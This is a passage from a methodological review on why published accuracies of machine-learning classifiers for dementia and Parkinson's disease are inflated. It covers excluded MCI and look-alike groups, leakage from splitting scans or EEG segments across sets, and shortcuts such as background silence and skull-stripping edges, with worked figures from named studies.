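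Usher-Smith and colleagues note that a test developed among hospital patients will typically lose sensitivity but gain specificity in a population where the disease is rarer. In the worked example, specificity likewise rises from 65% in the memory clinic to 79% in the general population, where fewer of the people without dementia have MCI. Usher-Smith and colleagues prefer the name "spectrum effect" to the older "spectrum bias" because it better conveys that a test's performance naturally varies between groups of people.

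Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, measured the average size of the error across 184 studies of 218 diagnostic tests. They used the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in people with the disease divided by the odds in people without it. This ratio was three times as high in studies that recruited patients and controls separately as in studies of the same tests in a clinical population (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5).

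A test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a diagnostic odds ratio of 81. Dividing that by three gives 27, which corresponds to a sensitivity and specificity of about 84% each. In the worked example, replacing the normal comparison group with the clinic's mix of normal people and people with MCI divides the odds ratio by 2.9, so a threefold inflation is about what one would expect for a disease with a large middle group. The threefold figure is not useful as a correction factor, because the effect varies widely between tests and later estimates of its average size are much less certain.

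When studies recruit patients and controls separately, the patients tend to be the sickest, which inflates sensitivity, and the controls tend to be the healthiest, which inflates specificity (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021, *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*). The design is still common in dementia research. *Machine learning applications in vascular neuroimaging for the diagnosis and prognosis* (2025), a systematic review of work on cognitive impairment and dementia, found more risk of bias in patient selection than in any other aspect of the diagnostic studies. The 19 studies with this problem had either recruited patients and controls separately or failed to explain their selection adequately.

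### One memory test with two comparison groups

Comparisons between studies are uncertain because the studies may differ in other ways. Dautzenberg, Lijmer and Beekman (2020), in *Diagnostic accuracy of the Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA) for cognitive screening*, removed most of that uncertainty by comparing the same patients with two groups. The MoCA is a ten-minute test of memory, attention, language and other abilities, with a maximum score of 30. It involves no machine learning, so model training cannot explain a difference in accuracy.

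The study took place at an outpatient clinic for old-age psychiatry in Utrecht, the Netherlands, between 2008 and 2018. After exclusions, 710 newly referred patients remained. A team that included a psychiatrist, a neuropsychologist and a geriatrician diagnosed 81 of them with mild dementia and 153 with MCI, without using the MoCA score. Another 459 had no cognitive impairment, although most of these had a psychiatric illness, and 17 cases were inconclusive. Dautzenberg and his co-authors also recruited 84 healthy volunteers over 60 from the acquaintances of patients and research assistants. The volunteers had no cognitive complaints or risk factors for cognitive problems.

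The researchers first tested how well the MoCA separated patients with any cognitive impairment, whether MCI or dementia, from people without it. The AUC was 0.93 when the comparison group was the healthy volunteers and 0.77 when it was the unimpaired patients. At the usual cut-off, which counts any score below 26 as abnormal, specificity fell from 73% to 37%, meaning that 63% of the patients whom the specialists considered cognitively unimpaired scored as abnormal. Sensitivity was 95% in both comparisons because the impaired patients were the same people.

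For dementia alone, the researchers used a stricter cut-off of 21, which gave a sensitivity of 90%:

| Comparison group | Specificity for dementia at scores below 21 |
|---|---|
| Healthy volunteers | 99% |
| Patients with no cognitive impairment | 78% |
| All patients without dementia, including MCI | 74% |
| Patients with MCI only | 63% |

Only 31% of low scorers had dementia, whereas a clinic that trusted the 99% figure would expect about 90%. Of the roughly 160 false positives, about 57 were people with MCI and about 100 were patients with no cognitive impairment. People with MCI were more likely to be misclassified, but unimpaired patients accounted for more of the errors because there were three times as many of them. Adding an MCI group to a study of healthy volunteers would therefore have solved only part of the problem in Utrecht.

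The MoCA was still useful there for ruling out dementia, since 98% of patients who scored 21 or more did not have it. The specificities may be too low, because only patients with suspected impairment had the full neuropsychological tests. The clinic followed the others for at least two years instead, so a few people in the unimpaired group may have had a slight impairment that nobody noticed. Their low scores would have been wrongly counted as false positives.

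Psychiatric patients are probably an unusually difficult comparison group, because depression and other illnesses can lower a test score. *Enhanced diagnostic accuracy for neurocognitive disorders* (Thomann, Berres and colleagues, 2020) studied the same test in 496 outpatients of a memory clinic in Basel and 283 healthy controls, and found no such gap. The 49 patients with normal findings averaged 26.5 points, the same as the healthy controls. This suggests that healthy volunteers were a fair substitute for unimpaired patients in that clinic, though 49 patients is a small sample.

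The Basel results depended on how ill the patients were. The AUC was 0.94 when the impaired group included both mild and major cognitive disorders (roughly MCI and dementia), and 0.86 when it included only mild ones. At a cut-off that gave 92% specificity, sensitivity fell from 84% to 65%.

Differences in disease frequency widen the contrast between the two clinics. Both are specialist clinics that used the same test with the same cut-off, but nine in ten Basel patients had a cognitive disorder, compared with a third of those in Utrecht. Based on the published rates and group sizes, about 96% of patients who scored below 26 in Basel had cognitive impairment, compared with about 43% in Utrecht.

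Age and education also affect the results. In *Spectrum Effect and Spectrum Bias in the Screening Test Performance*, Binetruy, Magnin and colleagues (2015) used a pair of short cognitive tests to distinguish 3,330 people with memory-related MCI from 1,522 people who had complaints but no measurable impairment. Overall sensitivity was 73% and specificity 75%, but across subgroups by age and schooling, sensitivity ranged from 44% to 93% and specificity from 39% to 95%. ADNI's highly educated cohort covers only one end of such a range.

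### Three groups with hidden labels

Machine-learning researchers have had their own large test of the three-group problem since 2014, a contest called CADDementia. Bron, Smits and colleagues (2015) describe it in *Standardized evaluation of algorithms for computer-aided diagnosis of dementia*. They set it up because published algorithms were hard to compare and nobody knew how well they would perform on unseen data. They included people with MCI as a third group because, in their view, testing only on dementia and normal cognition leaves out the patients who are most difficult to diagnose. They collected MRI scans of 384 people from hospitals in Amsterdam, Rotterdam and Porto, and gave contestants 30 scans with diagnoses and 354 without. The 354 scans formed the test set and came from 103 people with Alzheimer's dementia, 122 with MCI and 129 controls.

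Fifteen teams entered 29 algorithms, and nearly all of them trained on ADNI data. Accuracies ranged from 32.2% to 63.0%. Labelling everyone a control would have scored 36.4%. The winning algorithm used a linear classifier that combined brain volumes, cortical thickness, and the shape and texture of the hippocampus. It correctly identified 125 of the 129 controls and 63 of the 103 dementia patients, but only 35 of the 122 people with MCI (29%).

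The winning team also entered a second version of its classifier that differed only in the assumed frequency of each diagnosis. This version came second overall. It identified 41% of the MCI group, but only 71% of controls, compared with 97% for the winning version. Other entries identified up to 66% of people with MCI, with similar losses of accuracy in the other groups. The AUC is not affected by this trade-off, and no entry had an AUC above 0.63 for distinguishing MCI from the other two groups combined.

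Earlier studies comparing only dementia with normal cognition had usually reported accuracies of 80% to 90%, while the contest's best result on three groups was 63%. The worked example gives a rough estimate of how much of this drop came from adding MCI. With three groups of equal size, the single marker classifies 59% of people correctly, compared with 84% when it only has to separate dementia from normal cognition. It identifies 38% of the MCI group, and its AUC for MCI against the rest is 0.64. People with MCI are misclassified most often because they can be mistaken for either of the other groups. If MCI lay exactly halfway between those groups, markers with two-group accuracies of 80% to 90% would score between 55% and 65% on three groups. The contest's best result is within that range, so adding MCI could explain most of the drop without any failure to generalise.

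There were probably other causes too. The contest's dementia patients were 66 years old on average, about ten years younger than ADNI's, and their scans came from different machines. Tuning also inflated some entries' accuracy on the 30 labelled scans. One algorithm was 90% accurate on those scans and 56% accurate on the hidden ones, and another fell from 80% to 32%.

Research within a single cohort avoids those complications and shows the same pattern. In a benchmark that Bron and colleagues cite, standard methods applied to ADNI scans distinguished dementia from normal cognition with 80% to 87% accuracy, and MCI from normal cognition with 58% to 66% accuracy. CADDementia was also easier than diagnosis in a clinic, because its organisers, like ADNI's, excluded people with psychiatric disorders or other neurological diseases.

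### Higher scores since 2025

Some recent models separate three groups far more accurately. The model in *Neuro-Duo-MIL* (2026) combines MRI scans with clinical data. It classified 120 of 127 ADNI participants correctly (94%, 95% confidence interval 89% to 97%), including 59 of the 62 with MCI. For comparison, the paper lists an earlier neural network that scored 63% on the same task in ADNI.

Clinical data can inflate a model's accuracy if they include scores that helped to assign the labels, as the MMSE did in Altun and Cetinok's study. When the model in *Learning Biomarker Models for Progression Estimation of Alzheimer's Disease* (2016) used cognitive scores, it separated normal participants from Alzheimer's patients with 100% accuracy, and people with mild cognitive impairment from Alzheimer's patients with 96%. The researchers therefore left those scores out of their main test.

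The choice of task matters when speech is used for diagnosis. *The PARLO Dementia Corpus* (2026) tested a general-purpose AI model, without training it for diagnosis, on transcripts of recordings from several German centres. The model had to sort speakers into healthy, MCI and dementia groups. Its accuracy was calculated for each group and then averaged, so chance is 33%. With speech from the first part of the story and picture tasks, the averages were 43% and 46%. Adding speech in which people recalled the material from memory raised them to 59% and 66%, partly because the model recognised more of the people with MCI. A study of only healthy people and people with dementia might have missed how much the recall task helped to distinguish MCI from the other two groups.

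Researchers sometimes keep people with MCI in a study but simplify the classification task. *Recognizing Dementia from Neuropsychological Tests with State Space Models* (2025) uses recordings of cognitive tests from the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running study of residents of a town in Massachusetts. It classifies the recordings both as normal, MCI or dementia and as normal or "impaired", which combines MCI and dementia. The comparison is sensible, but each test set has only ten recordings per class, so a single recording can shift a class's score by ten points. That is too few recordings to draw a conclusion from the comparison.

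Another approach is to train a separate model for each pair of groups. *Development and validation of machine learning models with blood-based digital biomarkers* (2025) used one set of spectral measurements of blood to separate MCI from healthy controls (AUC 0.89) and another to separate MCI from Alzheimer's disease (AUC 0.86). A doctor would have to know which pair a patient belonged to before choosing a model. The healthy and MCI test samples also came from different cohorts, so differences in how the cohorts collected or stored blood may have raised the first AUC.

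### The case for leaving MCI out

There is a serious argument for excluding people with MCI, because MCI is a level of impairment with many possible causes. Some people with MCI are in the early stages of Alzheimer's disease, while others have depression, damaged blood vessels or a condition that will never get worse. The Utrecht clinic deliberately included people with psychiatric causes in its MCI group. Bron and colleagues question whether MCI is a diagnosis or just part of the continuum from normal cognition to dementia, and they expected its unclear boundaries to reduce accuracy in their contest.

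The boundary between mild cognitive impairment and dementia is particularly hard to identify from a scan because, under ADNI's rules, it depends heavily on whether people can largely manage their daily lives. Two people with identical brains could receive different diagnoses because one has a demanding job and the other has a spouse who handles the bills. A scan classifier that gives both the same answer will be wrong about one of them because of how the labels are defined.

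Comparing people with dementia to people with normal cognition is also a reasonable first experiment. A marker that cannot separate these two groups is unlikely to separate dementia from MCI, so researchers can discard it with little effort. Pavlou and colleagues note that deep-learning studies still typically begin this way, because separate groups of patients and controls are convenient to recruit and make it easier to establish a reliable reference diagnosis.

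Whether exclusion distorts a result depends partly on the question. Gavett, Fletcher and colleagues, in *Bias in estimating brain‐cognition associations by clinical diagnosis*, simulated data from ADNI's figures to study the link between brain shrinkage and memory loss. A sample from one diagnostic group gave the least biased estimate for that group. The combined sample generally gave the least biased estimates for the whole range from healthy ageing to dementia, provided that it contained enough impaired people. The study estimated a correlation, but the same reasoning applies to classifiers. An AUC of 0.92 for dementia against normal cognition is a fair measure of how well a classifier separates those two groups, but not of how well it performs when people with mild cognitive impairment are included.

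Accuracy at separating healthy people from people with dementia is misleading when a paper presents it as diagnostic accuracy. Memory clinics must also assess people with mild cognitive impairment (MCI), however uncertain their labels, and a two-group classifier will call each of them either normal or demented. Because the labels are uncertain, not every disagreement with them should count as an error, but papers should still report how the classifier handles these people. Researchers could run the finished classifier on the MCI group and report what share it labels as dementia, which doesn't depend on MCI being a reliable diagnosis. They could also test the classifier on a series of increasingly difficult comparisons. *Comparing machine learning classifier models in discriminating cognitively unimpaired older adults* (2025) does something like this with a Canadian cohort, comparing unimpaired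 people in turn with people who have only subjective complaints, people with MCI and people with Alzheimer's disease.

Many researchers use two-group classifiers to predict which people with MCI will later develop dementia, but this is a different task from diagnosing them now.

### Labels from PET scans and spinal fluid

If the main objection to including people with MCI is that their labels are uncertain, better labels should help. PET scans and spinal fluid tests can provide these by detecting amyloid and tau. Bron and colleagues recommended that future contests use either amyloid measurements or long-term follow-up to support the clinical diagnosis.

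Such labels largely solve the problem of mixed causes. They would identify most people like the 19 whose Alzheimer's diagnosis the ADNI autopsies contradicted. They also do not depend on the patient's job or spouse. But they do not show who needs care now, because a person with amyloid in the brain and no symptoms can be put in the same class as a patient with dementia. The measurements are also continuous, so a cut-off for "positive" creates its own group of people close to the threshold.

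Using biomarkers does not prevent a spectrum effect either. Suppose that researchers compare dementia patients who have amyloid with healthy volunteers who do not. This excludes people with MCI, patients with dementia from other causes and healthy people with early amyloid. The diagnostic labels would be excellent, but the accuracy would be even more misleading because the two remaining groups would differ more than before.

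*Machine learning-enhanced non-amnestic Alzheimer's disease diagnosis from MRI and clinical features* (2026) uses PET scans or spinal fluid to support its labels in one hospital dataset. It also includes a comparison group with cognitive impairment from other causes, including vascular dementia, frontotemporal dementia, dementia with Lewy bodies and alcohol-related dementia, so a classifier has to distinguish Alzheimer's disease from the conditions a doctor would consider. *AD-CARE* (2026), which tests an AI diagnostic agent on several cohorts, instead keeps everyone with mild cognitive impairment in a single group, whatever the cause, to reproduce the variability of routine practice. The first design is better for testing whether a model recognises Alzheimer's disease, and the second for measuring how often it would agree with ordinary clinical diagnoses.

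### The missing groups in Parkinson's disease

Parkinson's research has no exact equivalent of the MCI group, but its classifier studies often lack two groups of people. The first is people in the earliest stages, who may have lost their sense of smell or begun to act out their dreams years before any tremor. The second is people with conditions that resemble Parkinson's disease. Essential tremor causes shaking without the other symptoms of Parkinson's, and some psychiatric drugs cause stiffness and slow movement. Multiple system atrophy and progressive supranuclear palsy are separate degenerative diseases that even specialists can mistake for Parkinson's in the first few years.

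A study that includes only recently diagnosed patients and healthy volunteers from PPMI has no patients with these look-alike conditions. Its classifier may learn to recognise slow or shaky movement in general, which is enough to tell patients from healthy people.

Suppose a classifier flags 90% of people with Parkinson's disease, 10% of healthy people and 60% of people with a look-alike condition. In a study with equal numbers of patients and healthy controls, its accuracy and positive predictive value are both 90%. Among 100 patients at a movement-disorder clinic, 60 might have Parkinson's disease, 30 a look-alike condition and 10 neither. The classifier would flag 73 of them, 54 correctly, so its positive predictive value would be 74%. Since 60% of the clinic's patients had the disease to begin with, the doctor learns rather little from a flag. This weakness appears only when a study includes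 patients with look-alike conditions, so better labels or more healthy volunteers would not reveal it.

Healthy controls can also make the task too easy when they are much younger than the patients, as they were in Bridge2AI, a North American collection of voice recordings. *Demographic Confounding in Voice-Based Parkinson Disease Screening* (2026) found that, for both Parkinson's disease and dementia, age alone predicted the diagnosis in this collection about as well as a neural network that analysed the voice. In the dementia comparison, where average ages differed by 30 years, age had an AUC of 0.905 and the network 0.895. When the researchers included only people aged 60 to 80, the AUC fell to 0.60 for age and 0.81 for the network. The network's 0.81 may still be too high, because all 70 Canadian participants in the dementia comparison were patients, so the network could have benefited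 from any difference between Canadian and American recordings.

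## Experiments on data leakage and shortcuts within one dataset

Cohorts differ in many ways at once, so to isolate one cause of inflated accuracy, researchers use a single dataset and change only how they evaluate the classifier or only its inputs. They have found both data leakage and shortcuts this way. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the diagnosis in one dataset for reasons unrelated to the disease, such as the age gap in the Bridge2AI voice recordings.

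### Four routes of leakage

Wen and colleagues reviewed 32 studies, published up to January 2019, that used convolutional neural networks to classify Alzheimer's disease from MRI. These networks learn their own features from images. Wen and colleagues identified four ways that test data can leak.

The most damaging form of leakage is probably splitting the data by image instead of by person. Many studies cut each three-dimensional MRI scan into flat slices to get more training examples, and ADNI scans the same volunteers repeatedly. If slices or scans are assigned to the training and test sets at random, the same people can end up in both. For example, if each person has three scans and a fifth of all scans go into the test set, there is a 96% chance (1 − 0.2²) that the training set contains another scan of the person in any given test scan. With dozens of slices per person, an overlap is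 practically certain. The network can then match the brain to one in the training set and repeat that person's label without having learned anything about the disease.

In a late split, researchers separate people into training and test sets only after some step has used everyone's data. One example is selecting features on the whole sample, as in Vabalas and colleagues' experiment. Another is data augmentation before the split, in which researchers generate altered copies of each image to enlarge the dataset. Copies of one original can then end up in both sets.

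Pre-training can also cause data leakage. A team might train a network to separate Alzheimer's patients from normal volunteers, then adapt it to separate people with MCI from normal volunteers. Both tasks use the same pool of normal volunteers, so the final test set may include people whose data trained the original network.

Finally, leakage occurs when a study has no independent test set and uses the same people's data both to choose the model's settings and to measure its final accuracy.

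Wen and colleagues found clear leakage in six of the 32 studies. Ten more described their validation too vaguely to rule it out. Among the accuracies they list for separating Alzheimer's disease from normal cognition, none of the 13 from studies without detected leakage exceeded 91%, while six of the 11 from studies with clear or possible leakage were 96% or higher. The studies differed in other ways too, so leakage may not explain the whole difference. More direct evidence comes from a study in the "possible" group that had reported 99% and released its code. Two other teams that used the code got 82%.

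### Leaking on purpose

To measure the effect of data leakage, Wen and colleagues trained a network on slices from ADNI scans and deliberately split the data by slice, so the same person could appear in both the training and validation sets. Its balanced accuracy was 1.00 in all five validation folds, but 0.75 on the 200 ADNI participants they had set aside at the start. A network of the same design, trained with no person in both sets, scored 0.79 in validation and 0.76 on the same 200 participants.

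The leak therefore barely harmed the network, but it made the validation score useless. In AIBL and OASIS, too, the leaky network did no worse than the leak-free one. Somebody who saw only the 100% and the 75% would conclude that the network had failed to generalise, when its accuracy on new people had been about 75% all along. Leakage may also explain some of the other large drops in this literature.

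The inflation is sometimes smaller. Wen and colleagues cite an experiment by Bäckström and colleagues (2018) in which splitting repeated scans of the same people by image instead of by person raised accuracy by 8 percentage points.

EEG studies are especially prone to this fault because they routinely cut one long recording into many short pieces. Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, took recordings from 49 people with Alzheimer's dementia and 49 with memory complaints but no measurable impairment, all patients of a memory clinic in California. They cut each five-minute recording into two-second segments, about 150 per person, and trained a network using an unchanged design from an earlier study. Accuracy was 99.8% when they split the data by segment but 53.0% (95% interval 43% to 65%) when they split it by person, so the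 network may have learned nothing useful about dementia.

*Window leakage in clinical EEG machine learning* (Aggul, 2026) found the same in a public dataset of 100 people with Parkinson's disease and 49 controls. The classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The two-second windows overlapped by half, so neighbouring windows shared one second of signal.

| Data | People | Pieces split at random | People kept apart |
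|---|---|---|---|
| MRI slices, Alzheimer's (Wen and colleagues) | 466 | 100% | 79% |
| EEG, Alzheimer's (Brookshire and colleagues) | 98 | 99.8% | 53.0% |
| EEG, Parkinson's (Aggul) | 149 | 92.0% | 56.2% |

All the figures are balanced accuracies, except that Brookshire and colleagues report plain accuracy for two groups of equal size.

A simple model shows why the same mistake can add 8 points in one study and more than 40 in another. Suppose a leaky classifier recognises the person in a share r of the test items and labels all of those correctly, and classifies the rest with its true accuracy a. Its measured accuracy is then r + (1 − r)a, so the leak adds r(1 − a). For Aggul's data, r is about 0.82, which adds 36 points to a true accuracy of 56%. In Bäckström and colleagues' experiment, r would be about 0.8, but this adds only 8 points because the true accuracy was already around 90%.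 Leakage therefore inflates results most when the measurements carry little information about the disease, and a score of 95% from a leaky evaluation could come from either an excellent classifier or a useless one.

Brookshire and colleagues also trained a network to find epileptic seizures in recordings from 14 patients. Each patient contributed segments with and without a seizure, so recognising the person was not enough to label a segment. Accuracy fell from 79% to 65% when they split the data by patient. The drop was substantial but much smaller than in the Alzheimer's data, where every segment from one person had the same label.

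Cutting recordings into windows also makes accuracy estimates look more precise than they are. Aggul had 17,056 windows. If these were independent, the 95% interval around an accuracy near 64% would extend less than one percentage point either way. The best network in that study had a balanced accuracy of 63.5% when no person's windows were in both the training and test sets, and resampling people gave an interval of 55% to 72%.

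### Recognising the speaker

Voice studies of Parkinson's disease often collect several recordings from each participant. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, devised a way to measure how much of a classifier's score comes from recognising the speaker. They shuffled the diagnoses among participants, giving all of each person's recordings the same new label. The shuffled labels are unrelated to Parkinson's disease, so an unbiased evaluation should give an AUC of about 0.5. They then split the recordings evenly between the training and test sets, regardless of speaker.

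The data came from mPower, a study in which participants recorded themselves on their smartphones. The analysis used 11 men with Parkinson's disease and 11 without, each with at least 100 voice recordings. With shuffled diagnoses, the AUCs centred on 0.95. The AUC with the true diagnoses fell in the middle of these results, so there was no sign that the classifier had learned anything about the disease. The two groups were matched by age, which rules out age as the explanation.

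The same participants' phones also recorded how they tapped on the screen. On the tapping data, the score with true diagnoses was higher than nearly all the shuffled scores, so the classifier had picked up some disease signal along with people's identities. With more participants, up to 240 for voice and 290 for tapping, the shuffled scores moved closer to 0.5 but did not reach it. It is harder to tell 240 voices apart than 22, so splitting by recording is most misleading in small studies.

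Chaibub Neto and colleagues found the problem again in a widely used public dataset from Oxford, which has 195 recordings of 32 people, 24 of them with Parkinson's disease. *Detecting Parkinson's disease from sustained phonation and speech signals* (2017) lists studies that reported accuracies from 91.4% to 100% on this dataset, and notes that they did not state that they had kept the speakers in the training and test sets separate.

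Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, argue that test data should relate to the training data in the same way as the people on whom the system will be used. If an epilepsy monitor will learn from a patient's own labelled seizures and then watch for that patient's next one, it makes sense to test it on later recordings of the same patient. For a diagnostic classifier, repeated measurements from one person should not be split between the training and test sets, because anyone whose diagnosis is already in the training data does not need the classifier.

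Max Little, an early researcher on voice and Parkinson's disease, disagreed in part, arguing in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* that splitting by person leaves an important problem unsolved. Little (2026) develops the objection in *Explicit Mechanistic Causal Analyses or Interventional Trials Are Required*, arguing that splitting by person biases the error estimate because the training and test sets then differ in distribution, and that no form of cross-validation can remove confounding by age, recording conditions or identity. The point about confounding is right, as the experiments on silence below confirm. The complaint about distributions is less persuasive for diagnosis, because new patients also differ from the training participants and the test should measure the resulting loss of accuracy. Chaibub Neto and colleagues found that classifiers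 trained on few people performed poorly on new ones because the training data lacked variety, but they recommend recruiting more people rather than mixing each person's recordings across the split.

### How common the fault is

Saeb and colleagues found that 28 of 62 papers that used repeated measurements for diagnosis split them by record. Brookshire and colleagues surveyed 63 EEG studies that used deep learning for neurological and psychiatric conditions, and only 17 clearly split the data by person throughout. Of the 15 studies on Alzheimer's or Parkinson's disease, four did so and two more used both kinds of split. The survey was not exhaustive, and Brookshire and colleagues counted a study as leaky if the paper described cutting up recordings without mentioning people in connection with the split, so they may have misclassified some poorly described studies. The studies date from 2022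 or earlier, so the rate among current papers may differ.

It can still be hard to tell whether a recent paper avoided leakage. *A Pilot Study of VGGish-CNN as a Model for the Classification* (2026) used 189 voice recordings from eight people with Parkinson's disease and eight controls. The researchers assigned the recordings to training, validation and test sets before cutting them into 777 segments. This keeps all segments of a recording in the same set, but does not by itself prevent one person's recordings from being split across sets. If the data were split by person, a test set with a fifth of the 16 participants would contain about three people.

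Other programming errors can inflate a score by a similar amount. *Author Correction* (Iyer, Kemp and colleagues, 2026) lowered the reported AUC of a Parkinson's voice classifier from 0.97 to 0.83, nearly three years after publication, because of an "implementation issue" in the analysis code. It is unclear from the notice whether the issue was leakage.

### Diagnosis from silence

Splitting a dataset so that no person appears in both the training and test sets does not stop a classifier from relying on shortcuts, because a shortcut can also work for people who were not in the training set. Researchers often call this reliance on shortcuts the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unconscious movements.

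The clearest example of a shortcut in dementia research comes from the Pitt corpus, a large public collection of recordings of people describing a drawing of a kitchen scene. In *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) used one recording per participant, so no speaker appeared in both the training and test sets. They adapted wav2vec 2.0, a network pre-trained on large amounts of speech, to separate Alzheimer's patients from healthy controls. Its accuracy was 97.2% on the full recordings. When they cut out all the speech and trained the network only on the remaining silence, its accuracy was 98.9%.

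People with Alzheimer's disease pause more when they speak, so silence could in principle reflect a real symptom. But joining up the silences discarded the length of each pause, and the same procedure gave an accuracy of only 57.3% on Mandarin recordings of the same task, close to chance. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues trained the network on participants' speech and tested it on the interviewers' speech. It still classified the participant correctly 83.1% of the time, compared with 64.1% in Mandarin. The most likely explanation is that background noise or other recording conditions differed between patients and controls.

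The researchers tested this by removing steady background noise and equalising the volume:

| Recordings | Untreated | Noise removed, volume equalised |
|---|---|---|
| Pitt, full recording | 97.2% | 82.0% |
| Pitt, participant's speech only | 90.3% | 77.4% |
| Pitt, silence only | 98.9% | 63.1% |
| Mandarin, full recording | 81.0% | 80.7% |
| Mandarin, silence only | 57.3% | 58.8% |

About 63% of the Pitt participants were patients, so the 63.1% accuracy on cleaned silence is no better than labelling everyone a patient. The 82% for the full recordings is well above that and agrees with the Mandarin result. Speech probably contains a signal of Alzheimer's disease, but the recording conditions had added about 15 points to the accuracy. Cleaning hardly changed the Mandarin scores, which suggests that it did not remove useful information.

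*All I Hear is Noise* (Jouaiti and Ma, 2026) repeated the silence test on five other speech datasets, two of them on Parkinson's disease. It reports weighted F1 scores, which combine sensitivity and positive predictive value and are about 0.5 for guessing between two equal groups. One of the Parkinson's datasets, NeuroVoz, contains recordings of 112 Spanish speakers. With two standard sets of acoustic features, classifiers scored 0.71 and 0.68 on silence, almost the same as on the full recordings (0.72 and 0.69). With features from wav2vec 2.0, they scored 0.65 on silence and 0.75 on the full recordings. Removing noise cut the scores on silence to between 0.48 and 0.62, while scores on the full recordings were still 0.68 to 0.74. As in the Pitt corpus, the background contained information about the diagnosis, and the speech contained further information. The source of the background signal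 is unclear, since the NeuroVoz protocol states that everyone was recorded with the same equipment in the same conditions.

MDVR-KCL, a set of smartphone recordings of 37 people, gave a different result. Silence scored 0.46 to 0.59 and the full recordings scored 0.74 to 0.87, as one would hope. After noise removal, however, silence scored 0.87 with one of the feature sets. Testing on a fifth of the 37 people leaves only seven or eight speakers, so differences this large could be due to chance. Jouaiti and Ma conclude that silence often matched or exceeded full recordings across their datasets. For Parkinson's disease, their evidence supports this in one dataset and only with some features.

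The way recordings are processed can affect a network's performance, as can their content. *Demographic Confounding in Voice-Based Parkinson Disease Screening* took networks trained on one release of the Bridge2AI data and tested them on an earlier release, which contained the same people's recordings converted into images with a different number of frequency bands. The AUC was 0.618, even though most of these people had been in the training data, which should have made the test easier. The networks must therefore have depended heavily on the details of the conversion.

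### Traces of skull removal

Before training a classifier on MRI scans, researchers often use software to remove the skull and everything else outside the brain. This "skull-stripping" leaves the brain on a black background, with a sharp edge that the original scan does not have. In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) asked whether neural networks rely on that edge.

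One study used 990 ADNI scans of 159 Alzheimer's patients and 990 scans of 201 normal participants of similar age and sex. The scans were prepared with and without the skull. Black-and-white versions were also made by turning every point brighter than a threshold white and the rest black, which removes the contrast between grey and white matter. The same small network was trained on each version, using ten random splits that kept each person's scans together and three starting points per split.

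The network's accuracy was 71.1% on images that included the skull and 81.6% on images with the skull removed. When the skull-stripped images were converted to black and white, accuracy was 78% to 82%, depending on the threshold. The network therefore needed hardly any information about the tissue inside the brain to reach this accuracy. Maps of the image regions that most influenced its decisions highlighted the outline of the brain.

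It is debatable whether relying on the brain's outline counts as a shortcut. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, so the outline contains real information about the disease, and a radiologist would look at it too. Tinauer and colleagues aligned every scan to a standard template, but this does not fully remove the effect of shrinkage. The outline is a shortcut only to the extent that it reflects how the software draws the brain's edge.

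A further test used Austrian scans prepared with the same software. The network trained on skull-stripped scans fell from 81.6% to 72.9%, while the one trained with the skull stayed level at 72.3%, so the ten-point benefit of skull-stripping in ADNI disappeared. Brain volumes after skull-stripping also differed systematically between the Austrian and ADNI scans, which could explain the drop. But one of the networks trained on black-and-white images with the skull present fell from 72.7% to 51.9% even though the volumes in those images matched well, so something else must also have changed. The Austrian patients and controls came from two separate studies, which makes the comparison even harder to interpret.

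Wen and colleagues' experiments suggest that the effect depends on the network. Validation accuracy was nearly the same with minimal preparation (0.85) as with a fuller version that included skull-stripping and closer alignment to a template (0.86).

### What an external test reveals

Any test on new people exposes leakage between training and test data, whether those people come from the same cohort or another one. However, datasets with different names can contain the same people. ADReSS and ADReSSo, two sets of recordings widely used in dementia competitions, are cleaned versions of Pitt recordings, so a classifier trained on Pitt could be tested on people from its own training data. Similarly, 441 of the 442 people in the earlier Bridge2AI release are also in the later one.

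An external test can also expose a shortcut that exists in only one dataset, such as the background noise in Pitt, but it does not show why the classifier failed. If a classifier trained on Pitt did badly on the Mandarin recordings, differences in noise, language or patients could each explain the result. Training on silence isolates the effect of the recording conditions and needs no second cohort.

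An external test can miss a shortcut that both cohorts share, such as the age gap in the Bridge2AI recordings. Predicting Parkinson's disease from age alone in those recordings gave an AUC of 0.875, compared with 0.843 for the voice network. The network's AUC fell to 0.726 among American participants aged 60 to 80, which the researchers consider their least confounded estimate. They note that many voice datasets have a similar age gap. They examined 13 published studies of voice and Parkinson's disease, of which seven reported the ages of both groups and none reported how well age and sex alone would have predicted the disease.

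A classifier that only estimated a speaker's age from the voice, and did so perfectly, would reach an AUC of 0.875 if the mean ages of patients and controls differed by about 1.6 standard deviations. This assumes that ages are normally distributed with equal spread in both groups. In a second cohort with the same age gap, the classifier would again score 0.875 and appear to pass external validation. With half the gap it would score 0.72, and with no gap it would score 0.5.

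## Brain-scan classifiers tested in a second cohort

A classifier trained on ADNI scans can keep its accuracy in one outside cohort and lose much of it in another. Researchers can most easily see why by testing the same trained classifier in several cohorts.

### The same classifiers in AIBL and OASIS

Wen and colleagues trained five types of classifier on scans of 466 ADNI participants to separate Alzheimer's dementia from normal cognition, then tested them outside that cohort. Four were neural networks, which analysed the whole brain, the area around the hippocampus, three-dimensional blocks of the scan and flat slices respectively. The fifth was a support-vector machine that used maps of grey-matter density. They did not use the test sets until peer review of their paper was over, so they could not adjust the classifiers to suit the test data. The table gives balanced accuracies after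 training on one scan per person.

| Classifier | ADNI, held-out people | AIBL | OASIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support-vector machine | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Network, hippocampus area | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Network, whole brain | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Network, blocks | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Network, slices | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

Only the hippocampus network lost accuracy in AIBL, but every classifier lost between 11 and 20 percentage points in OASIS. Classifiers with such different designs are unlikely to share a flaw that appears only in OASIS, so the cohort probably explains the drop.

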